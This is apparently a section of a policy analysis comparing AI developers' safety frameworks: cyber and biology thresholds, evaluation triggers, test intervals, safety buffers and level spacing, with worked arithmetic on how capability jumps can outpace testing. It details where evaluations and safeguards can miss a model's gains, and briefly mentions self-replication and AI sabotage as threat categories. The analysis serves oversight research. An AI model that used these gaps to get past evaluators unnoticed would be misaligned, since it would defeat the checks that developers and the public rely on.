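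On this test, Opus 5.5, which has no cyber threshold to cross, is about as capable as a model that OpenAI treats as Critical. The two cells in the table therefore reflect differences between the companies' policies at least as much as between their models. The result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns hardened real-world systems.

### Why levels from different developers can't be compared

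Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI defines its High threshold by what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably hardened target. DeepMind defines its threshold by whether a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting DeepMind's, for example if capable attackers could already do nearly as much damage without it. The researchers consider these two thresholds close enough to align, but they found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold at either of the other companies.

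Developers also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold is measured against the tools of 2021. DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, according to METR. If those tools include competitors' models, Amazon's baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a better one, and a new Amazon model might never provide enough additional help to cross the threshold.

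The thresholds for AI research differ just as much. Anthropic's is met when AI capabilities progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company whose rate of progress tripled through automation would meet Anthropic's threshold but not that OpenAI test.

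Anthropic also clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider its threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A model could therefore do a large share of a company's research while the company remained below the threshold. The entry for Opus 5.5 partly reflects how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so it can't be compared directly with a test of whether one model can replace a researcher.

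Finally, developers differ in how much evidence they require before they apply a level. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex each as High in a new domain as a precaution, without proof that either model had crossed the threshold. A more cautious company may give the same model a higher level than a competitor would.

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing models by the harm each is expected to add. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h).

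expected harm = N × P × h

Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. The researchers then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the model is available. If restricting the model to vetted users makes that factor 0.1, the added harm falls to $40 million, although the model's capability hasn't changed.

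This gives every developer the same unit, but the inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the success rates, attack volumes and availability factors themselves. They put the current annual harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biology. Until someone can measure these inputs, the level names are useful mainly for tracking one developer over time, and only while it keeps the same definition.

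### Exploit development and vulnerability discovery

A single cyber level also combines skills that can improve separately. Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a way to do something unauthorized). An attacker who starts without a known weakness needs both skills.

Suppose a model finds a usable weakness in 80% of the programs it examines but can exploit only 5% of those weaknesses, so it succeeds against 4% of the programs. If its successor is no better at finding weaknesses but can exploit 50% of the ones it finds, it succeeds against 40%. When a model is already good at finding weaknesses, a jump in its ability to exploit them is enough to make the whole attack much more likely to work.

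Epoch's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend comes mostly from tests of exploit development. Epoch found no public benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so it counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had publicly recorded. The number rated High or Critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

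The timing fits, since Anthropic gave its partners the model on April 7. But organizations often record a vulnerability some time after finding it, so the April figure may include earlier work, and the model's full effect may have appeared only later.

The larger problem is that greater spending could also explain the increase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, through which its partners used the model to secure their software, and OpenAI's Daybreak program added to the total. The organizations would have produced the same increase in May if they had searched 3.6 times as much with an older model and each hour of searching had remained equally productive. The count shows that organizations found many more vulnerabilities, but not how many of them an older model would have missed.

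Later counts of vulnerabilities are important for anyone who has to repair the affected software, but they also lack a comparison with an older model on the same budget. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, were rated critical or high. Anthropic thinks the figures are too low because they cover only some of the partners.

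Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reports that small open models also spotted several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. This is only partial evidence, because recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The curl project is a harder test because the code library is widely audited and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

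This result is evidence against a large advance in finding vulnerabilities, but earlier tools may have left few in curl for even a much better model to find. The difference between models could be larger on software that nobody has checked as carefully, which includes most of the software an attacker might choose.

Companies with access to Mythos Preview were more positive. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it didn't find new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Both companies received free credits from Anthropic, and the Palo Alto Networks result doesn't separate Mythos Preview from its competitors.

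One internal Anthropic test comes closer to measuring discovery. Models have to find vulnerabilities in open-source programs and then exploit them, and a crash is the lowest level of success. Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. The odds of success roughly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, about the same increase as on CyScenarioBench. This suggests that Mythos Preview was better at discovery too, but the test combines discovery with exploitation, and outsiders can't inspect it.

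Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably that it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. Developing exploits helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real. The effect can be large even if the model doesn't find more vulnerabilities. If a person needs an hour to check each report, finding a real vulnerability takes five hours on average when one in five reports is real, and two hours when half are.

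Anthropic's access rules already treat the two kinds of work differently. Anyone can use its generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in source code they own. Approved defenders can also analyze malware and validate vulnerabilities, while simulated attacks require a higher tier of approval. Anthropic ran CyScenarioBench on Opus 5.5 at each access level. Without approval, its safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the defenders' tier, they intervened in 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under the tier that allows simulated attacks, they did not intervene in any attempt. A developer can therefore apply safeguards to the skill that has jumped without blocking the whole domain, if its tests measure the skills separately.

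### The case for one general factor

Some research suggests that large gaps between domains should be rare. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the test scores of dozens of language models. This method finds the combinations of scores that account for as much of the difference between models as possible. One combination explained about 80% of the variation, and three explained almost all of it.

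Ren and colleagues found a similar general component that year in *Safetywashing*, and scores on a test of hazardous knowledge correlated closely with it. In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with newer models and again found that general capability accounted for more of the variation in scores than any other component. The next component set Claude models apart because they were relatively good at tasks that require using tools and relatively weak at mathematics and images.

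If general capability explains most of the variation, a developer could predict dangerous capabilities from ordinary benchmarks. For example, a model with unremarkable general scores would be unlikely to excel at hacking. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, relies on this idea in one place. It sometimes lets a developer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of an already tested model.

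But a strong correlation across many models still allows a large gap in one of them. If general capability and cyber capability have a correlation of 0.95, general capability explains about 90% of the variation in cyber capability (0.95²), and the typical deviation from the predicted level is about 31% of the overall spread (√(1 − 0.95²)). If the standard deviation of cyber scores equals one year of progress, a typical model is almost four months ahead of or behind the level that its general capability predicts, and about one model in 40 is at least seven and a half months ahead.

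The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. If they range from small, old models to the latest ones, the correlation will be high, because the newest models are better at almost everything. Leading models released close together differ much less in general capability. If their spread is a third as large in the same example and the deviations stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.95 to about 0.7, and general capability explains only about half the variation. Developers of frontier models need to make predictions within this narrower group.

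The models in the 2024 studies also came before reasoning models, and Ruan and colleagues used tests of general knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not hacking. A general factor in such tests is good evidence that abilities usually improve together, but much weaker evidence that a new training method will improve hacking and virology by the same amount.

Mythos Preview fits the general-factor view better than its reputation suggests. It was ahead of trend by about seven months in cybersecurity and five months in general capability, as measured by Anthropic's index. Those estimates use different baselines, but given their uncertainty, most of the cyber jump could have come from a general improvement. GPT-4.5 and deep research show domains separating more clearly. They performed almost equally on virology questions but very differently in hacking.

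One likely reason a domain moves ahead is that its tasks can be checked automatically. Software can score hacking attempts during reinforcement learning, but checking a laboratory protocol requires someone to do the experiment, which may take days. AI companies also have commercial reasons to prioritize programming, and many programming skills are useful for hacking. Cybersecurity is therefore more likely than laboratory biology to move ahead after a round of reinforcement learning.

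In biology, specialized data may matter more. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences could become good at designing biological molecules while remaining poor at answering ordinary questions. General benchmarks would then be almost useless for judging its most dangerous ability. Targeted training can also help a general model catch up. OpenAI trained its open model on biology tasks and brought it close to the frontier on several tests. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to tell which of these causes produced a particular gap.

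### Triggers that depend on general performance

Full dangerous-capability evaluations are expensive, so some policies require them only after a cheaper test suggests they are needed. This is reasonable for a company whose models are far behind the frontier, but it becomes risky when the cheaper test measures a different ability from the one that could cause harm.

Magic, which develops coding models, has a policy that requires a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, or passes a threshold on Magic's private software-engineering tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from the spring of 2024, so the 50% trigger was close to the frontier of that time.

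Magic's policy covers four threats, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it uses a programming test, LiveCodeBench, to trigger its evaluations. That test is a sensible warning sign for automated AI research and a partial one for hacking. But a model with extensive biological training could score 30% on it and never trigger the evaluations of its biological knowledge. The danger is small if Magic builds only coding models, but the same trigger would leave a serious gap if another company used it for a scientific model.

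METR's template avoids most of this problem. It keeps a developer on low-cost testing only while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set limit on every general benchmark, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set limit on every low-cost test of a dangerous domain. The examples include BioLP-Bench for biology and eyeballvul for cybersecurity.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

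Full evaluations begin if any one condition fails. A model with poor general scores would still trigger them by doing well on BioLP-Bench, where the average expert scores 38.4% and GPT-4o scores about 20%. The condition about training data applies even if no available test can measure what the model learned.

The template leaves the limits blank, and how well it protects depends on which tests the developer chooses. eyeballvul measures how well a model detects vulnerabilities in code. A developer that relied on it alone could miss a jump like Mythos Preview's, which was clearest in exploit development. METR also suggests Cybench, which would have covered exploitation. Leading models now solve nearly all of its tasks, but it is still useful to a company behind the frontier, because the purpose is to notice when that company's model stops failing.

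After Google DeepMind has reviewed a model, its framework calls for another review if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance". The first condition could cover an advance in a single domain, but only if someone has looked for it. The second leaves room for judgment about which kind of performance counts. A reviewer who judges by average benchmark scores might see no material increase in a version that had become much better at exploiting software.

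DeepMind also tests its leading models against the levels for each domain, so this gap mainly concerns minor versions. Those can matter, as when OpenAI's hacking scores rose sharply with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under a rule like DeepMind's, a gain that large should lead to a new review, but the developer would have to run a hacking test to discover the gain.

Anthropic's reporting rules have a similar ambiguity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires the company to publish an additional risk discussion when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. The rule doesn't specify whether a large advance in one domain is enough. Anthropic runs domain tests on its new models anyway, so the ambiguity affects what it has to explain to the public more than what it knows.

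The straightforward remedy is to run a quick test in every domain on every new version, including minor ones, and to start a full evaluation if any test shows an unusual gain. This produces more false alarms. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would start an unnecessary evaluation about 23% of the time. That rate seems acceptable for a frontier developer, since a false alarm takes evaluators' time, while missing an advance can put a dangerous model into general use.

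### Domains without a threshold

Better triggers don't help if the policy contains no threshold for the domain. This was Anthropic's position in cybersecurity when Mythos Preview appeared.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. It described dangers such as the discovery of new exploit chains and large, hard-to-detect intrusions, but left the threshold and the required safeguards undecided. Anthropic said stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same capabilities. Anthropic promised to continue its assessments, aiming to settle the question in a later version, according to METR's account of the policy.

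The next major version, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category instead. Anthropic put version 3.1 into effect on April 2, five days before its partners received Mythos Preview. Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The sabotage row concerns harmful actions by the AI itself, so it doesn't cover a person using a model to attack a network. The July edition has no cyber row either.

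Anthropic's main safety policy therefore had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Anthropic still restricted the model, explaining that the large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold general access and use the model in a defensive program with a limited group of partners. The decision shows that a developer can respond to a jump without a threshold. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the policy, and the policy doesn't require the same response to the next model.

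A blogger argues in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that leaving cybersecurity out of the February policy was a mistake, and an especially strange one because Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. The blogger also asks, without asserting it, whether Anthropic instead moved the concern into Project Glasswing because it knew that the cyber capabilities of Mythos and all later models would make them unsafe to release under current conditions. The older policy had no binding cyber threshold either, so the February version dropped a promise to develop one and did not lower an existing requirement.

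The omission matters less for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic already protects its model weights because of the risk from biological weapons, and the same security makes it harder to steal a model to use for hacking. But a filter that recognizes questions about pathogens won't stop a request to break into a network, so a developer has to build cyber filters separately and needs some reason to start early.

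Anthropic may also have cyber thresholds outside its main policy. It addresses legal requirements that go beyond that policy in separate documents, and the European Union's code of practice calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers for cyber offense. Tiers in a compliance document could serve the same purpose as a threshold in the main policy if they require specific safeguards and Anthropic publishes them.

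Other developers have gaps in different places. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological threats, or for a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, and lists both as areas for research. By December 2025, xAI had set a numerical limit on how often its models could answer restricted biology and chemistry questions, but for cyberattacks it relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. xAI cited outside tests that placed its models below human professionals, a reason that would no longer apply once a new model reached their level.

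## How spaced thresholds are meant to absorb a jump

Developers try to set the score that triggers action below the capability level they fear, so that they get a warning in time. The gap between the two is the safety buffer, and how large it must be depends on how much a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, is the best example of this design to study because it quantifies both the gap and the improvement.

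### The 4-fold interval and the 6-fold buffer

Anthropic expected some overshoot because developers train models in discrete sizes, tests partway through training take effort, and the most serious tests can be slow, since they require extra fine-tuning. It therefore tried to limit how far a model could go past the trigger before anyone noticed.

It measured the distance in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without improving its methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

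Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the feared capability would appear.

Suppose the feared capability appears at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests are set to trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units falls just short, and training continues. The next test comes at 39.6 units, almost four times the trigger level, and the result is clearly positive. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 60.

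worst-case margin = buffer ÷ interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Most cases would be better than this. For example, a model at 5 units on one test would be at 20 on the next, leaving a 3-fold margin. If the tests fall at random points on a multiplicative scale, the median margin is also 3-fold.

Anthropic wanted the margin so that training could continue safely while evaluators worked. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a 1.5-fold margin lasts about six weeks. Under the same policy, finishing the tests and reaching a decision would ideally take about a month, leaving around 11 days to spare in the worst case.

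After a positive test, the 2023 policy allowed training to continue if the next level's security measures were ready. If they weren't, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. It could write new tests if the model was far from dangerous. If the model was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until those security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

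The weakest part of the design is the link between test scores and the 6-fold figure. To test autonomous capabilities, Anthropic planned to use tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the threshold. A model with only a 7% chance of success per try has about an even chance of passing each task, so the test is cautious enough to catch fairly unreliable models. But the policy contains no calculation that connects passing half the tasks with a sixth of the dangerous level of compute. Evaluators could make that calculation only if they knew how scores rise with compute beyond the best existing model.

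Anthropic dropped the 6-fold figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer a model would need.

### Gains that effective compute can miss

The calculation also assumes that effective compute, as evaluators measure it, captures all of a model's improvement. In the worst case above, an unmeasured improvement worth a doubling of compute would put the model at the equivalent of 79 units before the test, well past the feared level of 60.

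The table gives the chance of this for gains of different sizes. It assumes that Anthropic tests only at 4-fold intervals and that the model's position within the interval is random on a multiplicative scale.

| Unmeasured gain between two tests | Chance that the model passes the feared level before the test |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold or less | 0% |
| 2-fold | 21% |
| 3-fold | 50% |
| 4-fold | 71% |
| 6-fold or more | 100% |

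Many such gains come from post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training run through fine-tuning, better prompts or better tools. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth multiplies 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements, though the last figure is informal. If that figure is right, a year of post-training work produces a gain twice the worst-case margin.

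The 2023 policy accounted for existing enhancements by treating a model as needing ASL-3 safeguards if known techniques could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. Only techniques discovered after a test, or ones evaluators had failed to use, would therefore reduce the margin.

An evaluator who gives a model too few tokens could greatly underestimate its capabilities. On the graduate-level science questions described earlier, extra tokens made up for a roughly 10-fold difference in training compute, which is more than the 6-fold buffer.

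Reasoning training appears to have produced an even larger gain. OpenAI's o1 arrived about 13 months earlier than the rate of progress before April 2024 would have predicted. At 35-fold a year, 13 months of progress equals roughly a 45-fold increase in effective compute. This conversion is crude because it combines a general benchmark index with Anthropic's rough estimate of growth. But even if the result is ten times too high, the gain would still be three times the worst-case margin.

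Whether Anthropic's method would have detected such a gain depends on how Anthropic measured effective compute. The 2023 definition includes improvements in fine-tuning, so reasoning training should count. But the policy gave cross-entropy loss as an example measure, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining directly reduces this loss, while reinforcement learning need not improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. A model could therefore get much better at hacking while its loss barely changed, without triggering a test under the 4-fold rule.

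Extra pretraining probably made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text, but the model was far worse at hacking than OpenAI's deep research model. A developer who tracked only prediction loss could have considered GPT-4.5 the bigger step.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to measure performance on data more relevant to the risks, such as coding and science, but only during pretraining. It called the choice of method an open research question. It also said it had no metric for post-training improvements, so it would measure them in calendar time.

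The three-month test in the 2023 policy was meant to cover this gap. Because it took place even if measured compute had not changed, a hidden gain could go untested for three months at most. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 3-fold a year, three months of post-training work yields about a 1.3-fold gain, which fits within the 1.5-fold margin. Anthropic later moved to a six-month interval, over which the gain would be about 1.7-fold and would have exceeded that margin if the company had kept the 6-fold buffer.

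The calendar test works well against many small gains that add up. It is much less useful against a single new training method that brings a several-fold gain, because a developer can create and apply the method between two tests. The next test would then show that the model had already passed the feared level, with no earlier warning.

### The buffer in months

Effective compute is hard to measure for reasoning models, so it helps to restate the requirement in time. A buffer is large enough in the worst case if:

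B ≥ I + J + E + S

- B is the buffer, expressed as the number of months that ordinary progress would take to cross it.
- I is the longest time between two tests.
- J is the jump beyond trend, in months ahead of trend.
- E is the time needed to run the tests and reach a decision.
- S is the time needed to finish the safeguards after that decision, if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime.

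At 35-fold growth a year, a 6-fold buffer lasts about six months. Ordinary progress would take almost five months to reach a 4-fold increase, so the three-month test would usually come first. If testing takes another month, the remaining two months must cover both the jump and the work of finishing the safeguards.

The two cases in this table are illustrations, not estimates for particular models.

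| | Case that holds | Case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer (B) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Interval between tests (I) | 3 | 3 |
| Jump beyond trend (J) | 1 | 5 |
| Testing and decision (E) | 1 | 1 |
| Finishing safeguards (S) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total needed | 5.5 | 9.5 |

A five-month jump is about the size of Claude Mythos Preview's estimated lead in general capability. In the failing case, the interval and the jump already add up to eight months, so the model can pass the feared level before the test begins, and pausing after the result would be too late to prevent that.

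A credible promise to pause can make up for unfinished safeguards, but not for a large jump. If the jump is one month but the safeguards need another six, the total is 11 months. A developer that stops improving the model as soon as it has the test result removes those six months from the total, and the remaining five fit within the buffer.

More frequent tests help only partly. With monthly tests, the buffer would still have to cover 7.5 months in the failing case. To cover all 9.5 months on the original schedule, the developer would need a buffer of about 17-fold. On an ordinary trend, the tests would then trigger 3.5 months earlier, and the developer would have to pay for safeguards or pause while its models were still well below the feared level. A larger buffer protects more, but it is harder for a company under commercial pressure to keep.

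For the highest levels, no realistic buffer could cover the time needed to build the safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that adequate security for ASL-4 would require new research and several years of planning. A six-month buffer would have been too short without a pause, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

Anthropic's current promise, in the edition effective from July 2026, is narrower. It commits the company to delay only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Outside the listed situations, the company would "strongly consider" pausing. Wherever a developer is free to continue, the gap between thresholds must cover all the time needed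 to build safeguards.

The time-based condition also shows how faster progress weakens a fixed buffer. In 2024 Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as growth in effective compute of about 1,000-fold a year. At that rate, a 6-fold buffer would last about three months, and growth between tests would use up nearly all of it. The 2023 policy partly allowed for this by suggesting that higher levels might need tests at every 2-fold increase or a more cautious buffer.

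Finally, J has to be specific to the domain that the threshold covers. Mythos Preview's estimated lead was about two months larger in cybersecurity than in general capability, so a buffer based on general progress could be about two months too short for cybersecurity, even if everything else went as planned.

### Other ways to set the interval

OpenAI (2023) chose a shorter interval in its first Preparedness Framework, published that December. It planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Combined with Anthropic's 6-fold buffer, a 2-fold interval would leave a worst-case margin of 3-fold instead of 1.5-fold. But OpenAI did not state a buffer size, so no one can calculate its actual margin.

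OpenAI also required new tests after any "major algorithmic breakthrough". This rule suited reasoning training better than one based on compute, as long as someone at the company recognized the breakthrough in time.

Shorter intervals mean more tests, and each test may require special fine-tuning and can delay a training run. If a developer increases effective compute 100-fold over one generation, it has to run six tests along the way at 2-fold intervals, three at 4-fold intervals and two at 6-fold intervals.

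Google DeepMind chose the longest of these intervals. In its first framework, from 2024, it aimed to test after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A 6-fold increase means a model only about 2.5 times as large, because developers usually increase training data along with model size.

DeepMind planned to make this 6-fold interval safe with early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold, a score below the Critical Capability Level at which the company would prepare its safeguards. To have any margin, DeepMind would have needed the alert to come more than 6-fold before the critical level. If it came exactly 6-fold before, a model just under the alert threshold on one test could be at the critical level by the next.

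Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the 4-fold interval but required a full assessment only after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Instead of using a fixed buffer, Anthropic had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available enhancements. Its evaluators also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round of testing.

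Two features of that policy are worth keeping. First, if a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4-fold increase, so that tests became more frequent near the threshold, where extra tests are most valuable. Second, Anthropic set an early checkpoint for automated AI research, defined as the ability to independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached this checkpoint. A checkpoint like this works as an alert threshold and shortens the building time because preparation starts sooner.

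| Policy | When a test is due | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 6-fold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every increase of more than 2-fold, and after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Not paired with a number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6-fold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning (an aim) | Early-warning tests |
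| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4-fold increase, or six months of post-training improvements | Replaced by an argued case |

### The rules in force

The largest developers have since moved away from intervals based on compute. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy has no compute interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy's fixed dates now apply to Risk Reports.

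Anthropic has partly replaced the buffer with safeguards that are always on. Because its ASL-3 protections stay in place, it needs little or no time to build new ones when another model crosses CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons). For CB-2 (novel weapons), Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much more demanding and would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic can therefore absorb a jump past CB-2 more easily under its own plan, but only because that plan requires less than it recommends for the whole industry.

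OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its tests to deployments and relies on forecasts to decide whether a model also needs testing during development. A jump that nobody predicted would therefore not lead to an earlier test.

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' rules for when to test their models. Google DeepMind assessed risk before first releasing a new frontier model externally, and could run capability tests at the end of a pretraining or post-training run. Microsoft ran a lighter test during and after pretraining and before deployment, and repeated it at least every six months to catch post-training gains. Naver, a South Korean technology company, tested its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

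Few companies had rules this specific. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how clearly they had specified how often they would run tests. Anthropic received 100% and Naver 90%, but seven of the twelve received 10% or less. Anthropic's score was for an older policy, which it has since replaced, that set both a time interval and a compute interval.

The European Union's code of practice is broader. Companies that sign it agree to run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may depend on time, training compute, development stage, user access or inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer). Triggers based on inference compute are useful for reasoning models, whose abilities can rise when they use more of it. But each company chooses its own trigger points, so two signatories could test at very different intervals. A signatory must also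 send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

The code also includes a margin of sorts, since signatories must act both when a model's risks are unacceptable and when it is reasonably foreseeable that they soon will be. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. However, "soon" in the code could mean two weeks or a year. A company could make the commitment testable by stating how many months of progress it counts as "soon" and how large a jump it has allowed for.

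California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, summarizing any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The rule may expose a developer that has stopped testing, but it doesn't limit how far a model can advance between tests.

### The distance between levels

A developer can have a generous buffer below High and still be unprepared if Critical is only slightly above High. The buffer gives warning that a model is approaching High, but the distance between the two levels determines whether the same model can reach Critical before the developer has responded.

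A model just below the lower of two levels on one test can be well above it on the next. The increase can be as large as the time between tests plus the size of the jump, measured in months of ordinary progress. To keep that model below the upper level, the distance between the levels must be greater than this sum. With three months between tests and a five-month jump, the levels have to be more than eight months apart.

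That distance is only enough to keep a model from reaching the upper level unnoticed. If the developer waits for a model to cross the lower level before starting on the upper level's safeguards, D also has to cover the time for testing and for building those safeguards. With one month of testing and a year of security work, the levels would need to be 21 months apart. The developer can reduce this distance by starting the work earlier or by pausing.

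Safety frameworks describe their levels in words, so we usually can't tell how many months lie between them. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached High in biology if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, and Critical if that threat was "highly dangerous". Another pair of definitions differed in whether the model could help people with basic training, such as an introductory university course, or anyone. A single generation could plausibly cover either gap. The gap seems larger in cybersecurity, from working exploits against hardened targets to exploits of every severity "across all software projects".

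*Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's 2023 policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would instead define the levels by risk. It draws on other industries' limits for "societal risk", the yearly chance of an event that harms many people at once. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, IAPS found that the maximum tolerable frequency should range from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. The frequency people would broadly accept is generally a hundred times lower.

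IAPS tentatively suggests placing the ASL-4 threshold in the maximum range and the ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range. This would put adjacent levels about two orders of magnitude apart. For instance, if ASL-4 began at a risk of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million years.

Risk can rise much faster than capability, so even a hundredfold difference in risk between levels may leave little room. In an attack with ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 79% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 0.1% to almost 10%. If the number of attempts and the damage per attack stay the same, this one improvement would use up nearly the entire difference between the levels.

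The range of tolerances also causes much more disagreement than the spacing. It spans a factor of a million, so two developers could both follow the proposal and set the same level 10,000 times further apart than adjacent levels. Present tests also cannot distinguish a yearly risk of one in a million from one in 10,000. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, which the proposal would require.

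The proposal still has an advantage over levels described in words, because outsiders can challenge the distance it sets. IAPS also recommends separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse. A developer could then space its levels further apart in the domain where its models tend to jump further.

### When only the next level exists

Anthropic's 2023 policy left ASL-4 undefined, but Anthropic promised to define it and its tests before training any model beyond the ASL-3 trigger.

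This works if models advance one level at a time. If a training run went from ASL-2 capabilities straight to what would have been ASL-4, the model would pass all the ASL-3 tests, but so would a model that had barely reached ASL-3. Evaluators would have no ASL-4 test to tell the two models apart.

The emergency lockdown of the weights would still apply to such a model, but it could use only the security that Anthropic already had. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic wanted to make theft prohibitively costly even for states with help from many of the company's employees. A lockdown would limit who could use the model inside the company, but it wouldn't provide that protection, which takes years to build.

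The 2024 policy dealt more directly with the possibility that a model could move up two levels at once. It required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model needing ASL-3 safeguards did not also need ASL-4. Anthropic was still working on the thresholds for that assessment when it published the policy.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for weapons development and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The list became longer, but Anthropic no longer guaranteed that it would always have a higher level. The July 2026 edition has no chemical or biological threshold above CB-2, so progress beyond it would not cross another threshold.

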